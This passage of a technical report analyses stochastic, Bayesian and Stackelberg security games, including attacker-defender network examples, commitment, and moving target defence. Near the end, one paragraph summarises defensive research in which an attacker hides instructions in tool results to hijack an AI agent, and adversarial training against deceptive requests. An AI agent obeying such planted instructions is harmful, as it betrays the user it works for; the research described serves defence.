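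OpenAI announced a proof of the conjecture in October 2026. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of manuscripts by an unreleased OpenAI model, lists it as a quasilinear PCP theorem for PPAD, a stronger form in which the translation between problems barely increases their size. The two papers on stochastic games formulate the conjecture slightly differently, but *Fisher Markets with Approximately Optimal Bundles* (2026) shows that the formulations are equivalent, so OpenAI's theorem would remove the condition from both papers' results if its proof holds. OpenAI notes that the manuscripts are at different stages of verification and that results without a computer-checked version may contain errors. Results about economists' market models depend on the same conjecture. *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland–Zeckhauser Models* (Panageas, Shein and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's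 announcement but still states its own result as conditional.

If the recommendations may depend on the stage number as well as the state, we can get around the hardness by cutting the game off at a distant stage and working backwards, solving a small linear programme in each state at each stage. With δ = 0.9, 46 stages are enough to keep the discounted payoffs after the cutoff below 1% of the largest possible total. The hardness also concerns the worst case as games grow, so a particular small game may take only minutes to solve.

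An equilibrium that nobody can compute is also hard to interpret, which is the more awkward problem for security. In a zero-sum game, the defender's optimal strategy caps its loss whatever the attacker does, so it doesn't matter whether the attacker has done the calculation. A general-sum equilibrium strategy has no such guarantee, and the case for playing it depends on the attacker playing its part of the same equilibrium.

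### Lye and Wing's network

Lye and Wing worked through a general-sum example in which an outside attacker targets a small network: a public web server, a private file server and a private workstation. Each state records the software running on each machine, whether anyone has compromised an account, whether data is damaged or stolen, and how much traffic each link carries. Of about 4 billion possible states, Lye and Wing kept the 18 relevant to three attacks: defacing the website, flooding the internal network, and stealing data after planting a "sniffer", a program that records passwords as they cross the network.

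Each player has three actions in each state, one or more of which may be to do nothing. Lye and Wing set the transition probabilities by intuition and measured payoffs in minutes of the administrator's recovery time, using figures from a university network manager. Removing a compromised account and restarting the web server takes the administrator 10 minutes, and recovering from a defaced website takes 99. Because no recovery work can undo the theft of data, they set the attacker's payoff for it at 999.

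Lye and Wing found an equilibrium by solving a non-linear programme whose unknowns are both players' strategies and a candidate value for each player in each state. The constraints require each value to be at least what the player could earn with any single action in that state. The programme minimises the total excess of these values over what the strategies actually earn. This excess is zero at an equilibrium. The calculation took 45 minutes on a 600 MHz computer and produced one equilibrium, although they note that there could be others.

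When the system is operating normally, the attacker always attacks the web server. Once in, it defaces the site and leaves with probability 0.33, plants a sniffer with probability 0.10 and does nothing with probability 0.57. The sniffer could lead to the valuable data, but the administrator might find the sniffer first. The administrator removes the account and restarts the server with probability 0.67, and installs a sniffer detector with probability 0.19.

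Lye and Wing drop the option of doing nothing and rescale the probabilities of the other actions, so their attacker defaces the site 77% of the time. (For the administrator they print 88% and 22%; the first should be 78%.) Dropping the option is hard to justify for the attacker, since doing nothing is its most likely action in that state.

The state values are easier to use. The attacker's expected total is 716 minutes with an undetected sniffer on the web server, against 148 if the administrator has a detector in place. An administrator can use this comparison to estimate what a detector is worth, provided the probabilities are about right.

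Lye and Wing count the possibility of several equilibria as an advantage, because each one shows the administrator another way the attacker might behave. This is useful for listing attacks to prepare for, but less useful for choosing a response, because the best response to the attacker's strategy in one equilibrium may be a poor response to the attacker's strategy in another, as in the encryption example.

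The model's assumed payoffs also fit only some attackers. When the game starts in normal operation, the attacker's value is 210.2 and the administrator's is −206.8, so the game is almost zero-sum. An intruder who enjoys wasting an administrator's time might have these payoffs, but a thief who wants the financial data would have no reason to value a defaced home page at 99.

### Hiding the payoffs

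A wrong guess about the attacker's payoffs directly affects the defender's strategy. In a mixed equilibrium, a player randomises only between actions with equal expected payoffs, and those expected payoffs depend on the opponent's probabilities. The defender's probabilities must therefore make the attacker indifferent between the actions it mixes.

In the two-server game, let g_A and g_B be the attacker's gains from successful hits on A and B, and let V be its expected total from being inside. Finding A unguarded instead of guarded gives the attacker g_A, and it also avoids an expected loss of δcV from expulsion. The defender makes the attacker indifferent by guarding A with probability

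(g_A + δcV) / (g_A + g_B + 2δcV).

None of the defender's own losses appear in this formula. Similarly, the attacker's probability of hitting A depends only on the defender's losses.

Suppose the known thief still gains 3 from server A and 1 from server B, but the defender now loses 1 whichever server is hit. The defender still guards A 66% of the time. The thief used to hit A 34% of the time but now hits both servers equally often, although its own payoffs haven't changed. If a saboteur who gains 1 from A and 3 from B replaces the thief, the attacker still hits both servers equally often, but the defender guards A only 34% of the time. A defender who doesn't know which attacker is inside can't tell whether to guard A about two-thirds of the time or one-third.

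### Bayesian Nash equilibrium

With Harsanyi's prior, the defender can average over the attacker's types, and Bayesian Nash equilibrium extends from a single stage to the whole contest. Every type with positive prior probability maximises its expected discounted total, given the other side's strategies and the probabilities of the other side's types. For an attacker of type k, the quantity to maximise is

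E[ Σ δ^(t−1) r_att(z_t, a_t, b_t; k) | k ],

where the sum runs over all stages. The expectation covers the defender's possible types, weighted by π(ℓ | k), as well as both sides' randomising and the transitions. The condition for a defender of type ℓ is the same with the roles exchanged.

A single stage is enough to see the effect of the prior. The attacker is a thief or a saboteur with the gains above, and the defender loses whatever the attacker gains. The equilibria for a few priors are:

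| Prior that the attacker is a thief | Thief hits A | Saboteur hits A | Defender guards A | Defender's expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 100% | 0% | Anything from 25% to 75% | 1.50 |
| 60% | 75% | 0% | 75% | 1.35 |
| 80% | 44% | 0% | 75% | 1.05 |
| 100% | 25% | – | 75% | 0.75 |

For example, if the prior probability that the attacker is a thief is 60%, guarding A gives the defender an expected loss of 0.6 × 0.25 × 1 from thieves who hit B plus 0.4 × 3 from saboteurs, or 1.35 in total. Guarding B gives the same expected loss, 0.6 × 0.75 × 3 = 1.35, from thieves who hit A, so the defender is willing to mix. If the defender guards A with probability 75%, the thief expects to earn 0.75 from either server and is also willing to mix, while the saboteur strictly prefers B.

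When the two types of attacker are equally likely, not knowing the attacker's aim doubles the defender's loss from 0.75 to 1.50. The defender's prior also affects the thief, even though the thief knows its own payoffs. As the defender becomes surer that it faces a thief, the thief has to hit A less often. The thief can work this out only if it knows the defender's prior.

The defender's guarding rule changes abruptly when its prior probability of facing a thief crosses 50%. Just above that point it guards A 75% of the time, and just below it 25%. If the defender believes the chance of a thief is 60% when it is really 40%, and each type responds as well as it can to a guard who is at A 75% of the time, the defender loses 1.65 on average instead of 1.35. The extra loss is meaningful, but much smaller than the jump in behaviour might suggest.

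### Perfect Bayesian equilibrium

Bayesian Nash equilibrium is too permissive for games with many stages. It requires each plan to be optimal only when judged from the start of the game, so it places almost no limits on what a player plans to do in situations that the equilibrium never reaches. Suppose the attacker may choose to do nothing, and the defender can retaliate in a way that ends the contest, with a loss of 20 for the attacker and 50 for the defender. If the defender plans to retaliate after any hit, neither the thief nor the saboteur will attack, so the defender never has to retaliate and loses nothing by planning to. This is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium. But if a hit did come, the defender would not want to retaliate, since even losing 3 at every stage forever would amount to a loss of only 30.

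A perfect Bayesian equilibrium closes this gap by making beliefs part of the solution. It consists of a strategy for every type and a belief about the opponent's type after every public record h_t, under two conditions:

- After every record, including those that should never occur, each type's strategy for the rest of the game is optimal given its belief.
- Beliefs follow from the strategies by Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies.

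When only the attacker has private payoffs, let μ_t(k) be the defender's belief in type k at stage t, and σ_k(a | h_t) the probability that type k takes action a. After seeing action a, the defender's new belief is

μ_{t+1}(k) = μ_t(k) σ_k(a | h_t) / Σ_j μ_t(j) σ_j(a | h_t).

The transition probabilities drop out because they do not depend on the type.

The beliefs and the strategies have to be found together, because the same record of hits supports different beliefs under different strategies. Shapley could solve each state separately because the value of the next state did not depend on how the players had randomised to get there, but here it does. Suppose the belief that the attacker is a thief starts at 60%, and that a thief hits A 75% of the time and a saboteur never does. A hit on A then proves that the attacker is a thief, and a hit on B lowers the belief to 27%. If both types instead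 chose A or B with equal probability, either hit would leave the belief at 60%.

Bayes' rule is undefined when the defender sees an action that no type was supposed to take, because the denominator is zero. Suppose both types are supposed to hit something every night, and one night the intruder does nothing. The defender may take the intruder for a saboteur preparing for B or a thief who already has what it wanted. The definition allows either belief as long as the defender responds optimally to it. The belief affects whether the attacker gains by pausing, so it can determine which strategies form an equilibrium.

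## When one side moves or commits first

In simultaneous play, neither side can respond to the other's choice. Two other timings, which are easy to confuse, have a leader who goes first and a follower who responds. In visible play, the follower sees the leader's action before choosing its own. In commitment, the leader fixes the probabilities of its actions and the follower learns them, but does not see which action is then drawn at random. For example, a defender makes a visible move by installing a guard on one server where any intruder can find it. If the defender instead uses software that picks a server to guard at random every night, with odds that intruders know, that is a commitment.

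### One stage under three timings

In one stage of the two-server game, a successful attack on either server earns the attacker 1, but the defender loses 4 if the server is A and 1 if it is B. If the attack fails, both players get 0.

| Timing | Defender guards A | Attacker hits A | Attacker's gain | Defender's loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attacker sees the guard | Always | Never | 1.0 | 1.0 |
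| Simultaneous | 50% | 20% | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Attacker knows only the odds | 50% | Never | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the attacker sees which server is guarded, it attacks the other one. The defender then loses 1 by guarding A and 4 by guarding B, so it guards A.

In simultaneous play, each side must choose probabilities that make the other's two options equally good. The attacker earns the same from either server only if the defender guards each half the time. If the attacker hits A with probability y, the defender expects to lose 1 − y by guarding A and 4y by guarding B. These are equal at y = 1/5, where the expected loss is 0.8.

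Under commitment, the defender announces that it will guard A with probability x. If x is below 1/2, the attacker hits A and the defender loses 4(1 − x), which is more than 2. If x is above 1/2, the attacker hits B and the defender loses x. The defender therefore wants x as low as possible without sending the attacker to A. At exactly 1/2 the attacker is indifferent, and if it chooses B the defender loses 0.5.

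The defender uses the same odds in the last two rows, so the saving comes entirely from the attacker's behaviour. In simultaneous play, the defender would move its guard to B if the attacker always hit B, so in equilibrium the attacker has to hit A some of the time. A binding commitment stops the defender from moving its guard, so the attacker can hit B every time and still earn 0.5.

The defender's loss is 0.5 only if the attacker chooses B when indifferent between the two targets. If it chose A, the defender would lose 2. In a strong Stackelberg equilibrium, the follower is assumed to break ties in the leader's favour. The assumption makes little difference in this example, because a defender who guards A 51% of the time gives the attacker a strict preference for B and loses 0.51. Without the assumption, no best commitment would exist, because moving x closer to 1/2 from above would always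 reduce the loss, but 1/2 itself could be much worse.

If the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, the leader never does worse by committing than in a simultaneous equilibrium, because it can commit to its equilibrium probabilities and the follower's equilibrium play is still a best response to them. This guarantee does not hold when the follower sees the leader's actual move. Here, the defender would lose 1.0 instead of 0.8.

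### What each side has to know

A follower needs to know its own payoffs and what the leader has done or committed to doing, but not the leader's payoffs. An attacker who knows that the defender guards A 51% of the time can work out that B is the better target without knowing what either server is worth to the defender. In simultaneous play, the attacker would need to know the defender's losses of 4 and 1 to work out that it should hit A 20% of the time.

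The leader needs to know the follower's payoffs to predict its response. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (Muthukumar and Sahai, 2019) assumes that the leader knows the follower's preferences and the follower knows nothing about the leader's. If only the defender's payoffs are private, the secrecy therefore doesn't matter once the defender commits. If the attacker's payoffs are private, the defender may choose the wrong commitment. Suppose the defender guards A 51% of the time, but the attacker values A at 1.1 instead of 1. Hitting A now earns the attacker 0.49 × 1.1, or about 0.54, against 0.51 for B, so it hits A and the defender loses 1.96.

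### Taking turns over many stages

In a turn-based stochastic game, only one player acts in each state. We can put the visible guard into this form by splitting "inside" into three states. The defender places its guard in the first, and the attacker acts in the other two, one for each place the guard can be.

Turn-based zero-sum games are simpler than simultaneous ones. If only one player acts in a state, the matrix in Shapley's recursion has a single column or row, and its value is its largest or smallest entry. The player can take the action that achieves this value and has no reason to randomise. The rest of Shapley's argument still applies, so both players have pure, stationary optimal strategies.

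The simpler game is not necessarily better for the defender. Suppose the two-server contest continues with a discount factor of 0.9, and a failed hit leads to expulsion with probability 1/2. An attacker who always sees the guard never fails, so the defender guards A and loses 1 at every stage, for a discounted total of 10.

In simultaneous play, the defender still guards each server half the time. Its expected total loss, L, must be the same whichever server it guards, which requires (1 − y)(1 + 0.45L) = y(4 + 0.45L), where y is again the probability that the attacker hits A. The defender guards the attacked server half the time, so L also equals (0.5 + 1.5y)/0.325. Solving the two equations gives a y of about 30% and an L of about 2.94.

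If the defender commits to guarding each server half the time and the attacker always hits B, the defender loses 0.5/0.325, or about 1.54. No commitment can reduce this loss, even one that depends on the whole history. Whatever the defender does, the attacker can earn at least 1.54, the value of the symmetric game solved earlier, and the defender loses at least as much from each successful hit as the attacker gains.

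Turn-taking does not make general-sum games easy to solve, since the hardness proof by Daskalakis and colleagues used games in which only one player acts in each state. *Efficiently Solving Turn-Taking Stochastic Games with Extensive-Form Correlation* (2024) avoids the hardness by adding a mediator who recommends actions but reveals each recommendation only when the player is about to act. A leader can also combine such recommendations with a commitment. *Computing Optimal Strategies to Commit to in Stochastic Games*, by Letchford, MacDermed and colleagues, was an early paper to do this.

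### Where working backwards goes wrong

In a stochastic game, the leader commits to a whole policy, which is a rule for every state or even every history, and the follower chooses its best policy in response. Let BR(π_L) be the set of follower policies that are best responses to the leader's policy π_L. A strong Stackelberg equilibrium solves

max over π_L of [ max over π_F in BR(π_L) of v_L(π_L, π_F) ],

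where v_L is the leader's expected discounted total. The inner maximum is the tie-breaking rule.

It is tempting to solve this as Shapley solved zero-sum games, by finding the best commitment in each state and carrying the resulting values back to earlier states. Dibangoye, Le Marre and colleagues (2025), in *On Dynamic Programming Theory for Leader-Follower Stochastic Games*, show with a short game called the centipede that this can fail. Two players take turns to end the game or let it continue. The leader has the first and third moves and the follower has the second and fourth. If a player ends the game, the payoffs are:

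| Who ends the game | Leader gets | Follower gets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leader, at move 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Follower, at move 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Leader, at move 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Follower, at move 4 | 2 | 4 |

At move 4, the follower ends the game and gets 4. At move 3, the leader ends the game and gets 3, because continuing would give 2. At move 2, the follower therefore expects 1 from continuing, and ends the game to get 2. At move 1, the leader expects 0 from continuing, and ends the game to get 1.

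Now suppose the leader commits to continuing at both of its moves. The follower can get 2 at move 2 or 4 at move 4, so it waits, and the leader gets 2. The commitment doubles the leader's payoff, even though the leader gives up 3 at move 3 to get 2. The follower continues at move 2 because the leader has promised to continue at move 3. A leader who works backwards misses this benefit because it judges move 3 only by what follows it.

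The leader also has a reason to break its promise once the follower has relied on it. Zhang and Zhou (2025), in *Stackelberg Stopping Games*, call this time inconsistency, because the best plan at the start is no longer the best plan later. In their example, a sponsor leads and a developer follows, and either can end a joint project at time 0, 1 or 2. The developer would withdraw immediately if it expected the sponsor to stop at time 1, so the sponsor does best by promising to continue until time 2. At time 1, however, the sponsor would rather stop. Zhang and Zhou show that the leader's first move can depend on whether it can bind itself to a plan, plans around its own future temptations, or moves simultaneously with the follower. They also show that a best randomised commitment may not exist, because the follower's response can jump when the leader's probabilities change slightly.

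The defender in the two-server game faces the same temptation within a single stage. Once the attacker has chosen B, the defender could cut its loss from 0.5 to zero by guarding B that night. An attacker who expects this will not choose B. The defender therefore benefits from commitment only if something, such as software that nobody can override, makes it keep to the probabilities it committed to.

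### When no stationary policy is best

A stationary policy is a strong Stackelberg equilibrium in the usual sense only if it is the best for the leader from every starting state. *Policy Iteration for Two-Player General-Sum Stochastic Stackelberg Games* (Kudo and Akimoto, 2024) gives a two-state game in which no stationary policy meets this condition, and credits the example to a seminar talk by Alain Jean-Marie.

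We can read the game as one in which a defender wants to study an intruder in a network with two monitored segments. The defender earns 1 for each stage in which the intruder stays put. At each stage, the defender either leaves the intruder alone or flushes the intruder's segment, which pushes the intruder into the other one and makes it lose 2. If left alone, the intruder can stay and earn nothing, or move to the other segment and earn 1. Both sides have a discount factor of 0.9.

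If the defender never flushes either segment, the intruder keeps moving and the defender earns nothing. If the defender always flushes segment 2 and never segment 1, an intruder who moves out of segment 1 earns 1 and then loses 2 a stage later, for a discounted total of 1 − 1.8 = −0.8, so it stays. The defender's total is then 10 if the intruder starts in segment 1, but 9 if it starts in segment 2, because the defender needs the first stage to flush it out. Always flushing segment 1 and never segment 2 gives the defender 9 and 10 instead. No stationary policy earns 10 from both starting segments, so none is best from both.

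A defender with a memory could do so by leaving the intruder alone in its starting segment and flushing the other segment. This policy has to depend on where play began, which the current state does not record.

In *Computing Stackelberg Equilibria in Discounted Stochastic Games* (2012), Vorobeychik and Singh modelled security policies that change over time and claimed that stationary policies are enough for the leader. They later issued a corrected version, and Goktas, Zhao and Greenwald, in *Zero-Sum Stochastic Stackelberg Games* (2022), summarise Vorobeychik and Singh's work as showing that stationary equilibria do not exist in general. The original claim does hold for some classes of game, including team games.

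Another such class has myopic followers, who care only about their payoff at the current stage. In *Stationary Strong Stackelberg Equilibrium in Discounted Stochastic Games*, Bucarey and colleagues (2022) proved that an equilibrium exists with these followers and can be found by working backwards. A myopic follower ignores promises about later stages, so the leader gains nothing by making them. Myopia may describe an opportunist who grabs whatever is exposed, but it poorly describes a state-sponsored intruder who spends months preparing.

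For other followers, Kudo and Akimoto show that the state-by-state method can settle on a policy that is bad for the leader. They suggest looking for Pareto-optimal policies, which no other policy can improve on in one state without doing worse in another. Both of the defender's policies above are Pareto-optimal. Their algorithm never makes the leader worse off from one round to the next, but they prove that it reaches a Pareto-optimal policy only if the leader is myopic.

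### Planning over credible sets

In December 2025, Dibangoye and colleagues restored a form of working backwards by redefining the state. The leader builds its policy one stage at a time. For each partial policy, the new state is a "credible set", which contains the probabilities of all the histories that could have resulted from each way the follower could have played so far. When the leader adds a rule for the next stage, one credible set leads to exactly one other, so the leader faces an ordinary planning problem with no opponent.

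The method assigns payoffs only once the leader's policy is complete. It then takes the record in the last set with the highest total for the follower, breaking ties in the leader's favour. In the centipede game, if the leader continues at move 1 and ends the game at move 3, the follower can bring about payoffs of (0, 2) or (3, 1). It prefers the first, so the policy is worth 0 to the leader. If the leader continues at both moves, the follower can bring about (0, 2), (2, 4) or a final outcome that gives it at most 4, so the policy is worth 2. Ending the game at move 1 is worth 1, so the leader continues at both moves.

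Dibangoye and colleagues prove that this translation preserves the leader's best payoff, but the number of records grows quickly with the number of stages. They discard some records that are worse for both players, and plan over a sample of credible sets instead of all of them. The resulting error shrinks as the sample covers the possible sets more closely.

They also prove that finding the best deterministic, memoryless policy for the leader is NP-hard. The proof starts from the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which asks whether a route through a network can visit every point exactly once and return to the start. The leader walks through the network and earns 1 whenever it leaves the starting point. With a discount factor of 1/2, repeating a loop of n steps is worth 1/(1 − 2⁻ⁿ), so each loop length gives a different total. The follower can refuse to play before the walk starts, and its payoffs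 make it do so if the leader's total would be too high. The leader can then reach a certain target total only with a loop of exactly the right length, which visits every point. A fast method for finding the leader's best policy would therefore solve the Hamiltonian cycle problem too. The theorem does not cover random policies, which most security commitments need.

The experiments compared several planning methods on five small games. The table shows what the leader earned in three of them.

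| Game | Stages | Leader may use its whole history | Leader uses only the state | Working backwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Centipede | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Centipede | 6 | 4.67 | 4.67 | 1 |
| Match | 3 | 0 | −1000 | −1000 |
| Match | 6 | 0 | −2000 | −2000 |
| Patrolling | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the centipede game, the leader needs no memory and does worse only if it plans by working backwards. In Match, a game from Vorobeychik and Singh's work, a leader without memory does badly even when it plans over credible sets. In Patrolling, the test closest to the two-server game, all the methods do equally well, though six stages is a short contest. Working backwards takes 0.14 seconds there, while planning with the whole history takes 66. Two older exact methods were slower still, and neither could handle three stages in any of the five games within the ten-minute limit.

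In these experiments both players see the state, but neither sees the other's actions unless the state records them. In the two-server game, where both sides see past hits and guards, the leader could also make its policy depend on what the follower has done.

### Why zero-sum games escape

In the centipede game, the leader's promise works because it leaves both players better off than stopping at move 2. No promise can do this in a zero-sum game, where any gain to the follower is an equal loss to the leader. Threats don't help either, because the leader would already choose to do whatever hurts the follower. The leader's best plan therefore stays best as play goes on.

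Ties among the follower's best responses also stop mattering, because they all give the leader the same loss. Shapley's optimal stationary strategy guarantees the value from every state against any opponent, so a leader can announce it without doing worse. If the two-server defender lost 1 on either server, it would lose 0.5 per stage whether it committed first or played simultaneously.

Letting the follower see the leader's action still makes a zero-sum game different from one with simultaneous moves, but working backwards remains valid. Goktas and colleagues study games in which the leader's action may also limit the follower's options, as when a defender disconnects a server so the attacker can no longer target it. They modify Shapley's procedure by replacing the value of each stage's matrix game with the best the leader can do when the follower sees its action and responds. They prove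 that an equilibrium in stationary policies exists and that repeating the modified procedure finds it in polynomial time.

### Which timing fits which conflict

An intruder can often find a firewall rule or a fixed sensor by scanning, so these are visible moves. Commitment suits a defence that software re-randomises often enough to keep its current position secret, while attackers learn its long-run odds. Simultaneous play suits a live incident in which neither side has time to study the other and the defender improvises. Sometimes the attacker moves first. If the defender in the two-server game could see which server the attacker was about to hit, it would guard that server and lose nothing.

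Recent models of attacks on language models have the defender move second. In *MAGIC*, Wen, He and colleagues (2026) train one model to write deceptive requests and another to answer them safely. The defending model sees each request before it responds, so they look for a subgame perfect equilibrium, in which the defender's response is optimal for every possible request, including those the attacker never sends in equilibrium. If the defender can always refuse safely, it answers every request safely at such an equilibrium, whereas earlier work using Nash equilibrium guaranteed safety only on average over the attacker's requests. The guarantee applies to the equilibrium, which training only approximates. In *CoER*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) model an AI agent that uses tools such as email and web pages, while an attacker hides instructions in what those tools return. Their game is turn-based.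 It is general-sum because, when an attack fails, the defender's payoff still depends on whether it completed the user's task. After training against attackers that adapted during each task, the agent fell for 0.2% of attacks, down from 41.3%, and completed its task safely 76.2% of the time, up from 39.6%. Neither side sees the full state, and the designers set both sides' payoffs.

*Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (Kouam and Rass, March 2026) compares three levels of attacker knowledge in conventional networks. The defender places a fixed number of sensors on an attack graph, a map of the steps by which an intruder can move towards its target. An informed attacker sees the placement, while a blind attacker treats every placement as equally likely. A partly informed attacker has beliefs of varying accuracy, which the defender can influence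 by leaking misleading signs of where its sensors are. Against a given placement, an attacker with wrong beliefs can never do better than one who sees the sensors, so the informed attacker is the worst case for the defender.

Their smallest example has an entry point, a target and three routes between them. If the attacker meets no sensor, the two short routes, through B and through C, each succeed with probability 0.80, and a longer route through D and E succeeds with probability 0.35. The defender has one sensor. An attacker who knows where it is avoids it and succeeds with probability 0.80. An attacker who believes that each of the four nodes is equally likely to hold the sensor expects to succeed with probability 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.60 on either short route. If the defender can predict which route this attacker will take, it can put the sensor there and stop the attack.

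Kouam and Rass call the informed case a Stackelberg game, but this report calls it visible play. They allow the defender only definite placements because, they argue, organisations find random ones hard to carry out. This restriction weakens the defence. If the defender instead tosses a hidden coin to choose between B and C, an attacker who knows about the coin but not the result succeeds with probability 0.40 on a short route and 0.35 on the long one. Randomising halves the attacker's best chance of success without deceiving the attacker.

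On larger networks, the attacker's knowledge affected the best sensor placement in some cases but not others. On the attack graph of an industrial robot, the MiR100, most routes pass through a few nodes, and the defender's best placement was the same in all three cases. On Unguard, a deliberately vulnerable web application with 33 nodes and many alternative routes, the best placements differed. With five sensors on Unguard, the best placement held the attacker's chance of success to 0.09, compared with 0.275 when the defender guarded the shortest routes. These models assume that sensors never fail and that the defender does not know where the intruder is, so the state is not shared, unlike in the two-server game.

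### Commitments seen through a few samples

An attacker rarely learns the defender's exact probabilities and more often estimates them from the actions it observes. Muthukumar and Sahai study the case where the follower sees N independent draws from the leader's strategy and responds as if the observed frequencies were the true probabilities.

In one of Muthukumar and Sahai's games, the leader plays its first action with probability p. It earns p if p is at most 1/2, and −p if p is higher, because the follower then switches its response. The best commitment is p = 1/2, which earns 1/2 if the follower knows p. But a follower who estimates p from an odd number of observed actions will overestimate it half the time and switch. The leader earns 1/2 and −1/2 equally often, for an average of zero. More observations bring the estimate closer to 1/2, but it is still too high half the time. Muthukumar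 and Sahai prove that in games where the leader has two actions, the loss never disappears as the number of observations N grows, provided that the best commitment is random and the leader's payoff jumps there.

The two-server defender has the same problem. Suppose it guards each server half the time and the attacker watches for 25 nights. With probability 1/2, the attacker sees the guard at A on 12 nights or fewer and hits A. The defender then loses 2, and otherwise loses 0.5, so it loses 1.25 on average. This is worse than simultaneous play, and worse even than letting the attacker see the guard.

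Muthukumar and Sahai move the commitment away from the point where the follower switches, by a margin that shrinks as the follower sees more. If the defender guards A 65% of the time, the attacker hits A after only about 6% of its 25-night watches, and the defender's average loss falls to about 0.70. With 401 nights of observation, guarding A 55% of the time gives an average loss of about 0.58. In general, the gap between such a commitment's payoff and the ideal payoff shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of observations. The leader can gain little by keeping the follower confused, since no commitment can beat the ideal payoff by more than an amount that shrinks at the same rate. In random five-target security games, the exact Stackelberg commitment did much worse on average than the adjusted one, even with many observations.

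Zero-sum games are again an exception, because a follower who misreads the leader's odds can only respond less well, which helps the leader. In one of Muthukumar and Sahai's zero-sum examples, a leader whose ideal payoff is 1/2 gets 3/4 if the follower sees only one draw.

The same margin protects the defender against small mistakes about the attacker's payoffs. If the attacker knows the odds, a defender who guards A 60% of the time loses 0.6 instead of 0.5, but the attacker will keep hitting B unless it values A more than 1.5 times as much as B. Larger differences require a larger margin, which increases the defender's loss. The thief values A three times as much as B, so the defender must guard A more than 75% of the time to be sure the thief hits B. The saboteur also hits B at those odds, but the defender then loses more than 0.75.

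## Committing against an attacker of unknown type

A defender who cannot tell a thief from a saboteur still has to choose one set of odds. In a Bayesian Stackelberg game, the leader commits to a single strategy x, each type of follower responds according to its own payoffs, and the leader chooses x to do best on average over the types:

max over x of Σ_k π(k) u_L(x, b_k(x)).

Here π(k) is the prior probability of type k, b_k(x) is that type's best response (with ties broken in the leader's favour), and u_L is the leader's payoff.

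### How a second type changes the commitment

Take one stage of the two-server game with the same thief and saboteur, and let the defender again lose 4 from a successful hit on A and 1 from a successful hit on B. Both types know the odds. The thief hits B only if the defender guards A at least 75% of the time, while 25% is enough for the saboteur. Every other commitment is worse than one of these two:

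| Defender guards A | Loss to a thief | Loss to a saboteur | Average loss, 10% thieves | Average loss, 50% thieves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 3.00 (hits A) | 0.25 (hits B) | 0.525 | 1.625 |
| 75% | 0.75 (hits B) | 0.75 (hits B) | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Against a known saboteur, the defender's best commitment is to guard A 25% of the time. This holds until the chance of a thief passes 2/11, or about 18%, when the best commitment jumps to 75%. A defender who is 80% sure of facing a saboteur therefore guards A as often as it would against a known thief. If the two types are equally likely, the defender loses 0.75 on average, compared with 0.5 if it knew the type.

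### Why the computation is hard

With one type, the defender can go through the attacker's actions one at a time. For each action, a linear program finds the best commitment that makes that action the attacker's best response, and the defender keeps the best result. With several types, the defender has to try every combination of responses, one for each type. Three types with 269, 34 and 48 possible attacks, as in the web application discussed below, give 439,008 combinations. Ten types with 50 attacks each give about 10¹⁷.

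Albert, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) note in *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* that the problem is NP-hard, so cleverer methods cannot always avoid this growth unless P = NP. The problem is hard because the conditions for steering different types can conflict. Suppose each site in a network has its own type of attacker, and all types are equally likely. The attacker at site v earns 1 from an attack if the defender is at an unlinked site, loses K − 1 if the defender is at v, and earns a huge amount if the defender is at a site linked to v. It refrains from attacking only if the defender spends at least 1/K of its time at v and almost none at the linked sites. The defender can therefore deter K types only if the network has K sites with no links between them. Deciding whether such a set exists is a standard NP-hard problem, and a fast method for finding the best commitment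 would solve it.

In practice, researchers write the whole problem as a mixed-integer program, in which some variables must be 0 or 1. Li, Shen and Zheng (2020), in *Spatial-Temporal Moving Target Defense*, use a variable n_{k,a} that is 1 if type k chooses attack a, and a number v_k for the most that type k can earn. Each type chooses exactly one attack, and every attack must satisfy

0 ≤ v_k − u_k(x, a) ≤ (1 − n_{k,a})B,

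where u_k is the type's expected payoff and B is a very large number. For the chosen attack, the right-hand side is zero, so the attack must earn v_k. For the others, the upper limit is too large to matter.

A solver starts by letting the 0-or-1 variables take fractional values, which makes the problem easy and gives a bound on the best solution. It then fixes the variables to 0 or 1 one by one and drops any branch whose bound is worse than a solution it already has. The web application needs 351 such variables, and *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Markov Games* (Sengupta and Kambhampati, 2020) reports solving games of that size within a second.

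Running time is still a problem when there are many targets. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-determinant Strategy for Moving Target Defense*, avoid the integer program with a rule that depends only on both sides' last actions and forces a linear relationship between their average payoffs, whatever the attacker does. They prove that the best such rule earns at most the Stackelberg payoff, and give conditions under which it earns exactly that. Their method assumes the attacker's payoffs are known.

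### Switching defences

In moving target defence, the main application of these games to computer security, the defender regularly changes the system's configuration so that what an attacker learned while scouting goes out of date. *Moving Target Defense for Web Applications using Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (Sengupta, Vadlamudi and colleagues, 2016) models a web application that can run on Python or PHP with a MySQL or PostgreSQL database. The defender commits to a probability for each configuration, and switching between configurations has a cost.

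Sengupta and colleagues took the attacks from a public database of software vulnerabilities, which scores each one for impact and exploitability. The defender loses the impact score of a successful attack, while the attacker earns a score that combines impact and exploitability. Each attacker type has a level of expertise in certain technologies and a probability that a security expert supplies. They acknowledge that an accurate prior is a strong assumption.

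Their rule for assigning attacks to attacker types appears to be reversed. A type can use an attack if its expertise is at least as high as the attack's exploitability score, because they take a high score to mean a difficult attack. A high score means an easy attack, as Li, Shen and Zheng note. The printed rule therefore gives the least skilled attackers only the hardest attacks. If the code followed it, the experiments below, which reuse this game, have the same mistake.

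### The Bayesian Stackelberg Markov game

A one-stage game cannot make the next configuration depend on the current one, even though the cost of switching does. Sengupta and Kambhampati added states to remove this restriction. Their Bayesian Stackelberg Markov game has these parts:

| Part | Symbol | Content |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Players | P | A defender, who leads, and t types of attacker |
| States | S | A finite set, such as the possible configurations |
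| Type distributions | Θ | For each state s, a probability θ_s for each type |
| Actions | A | What the defender and each type can do in each state |
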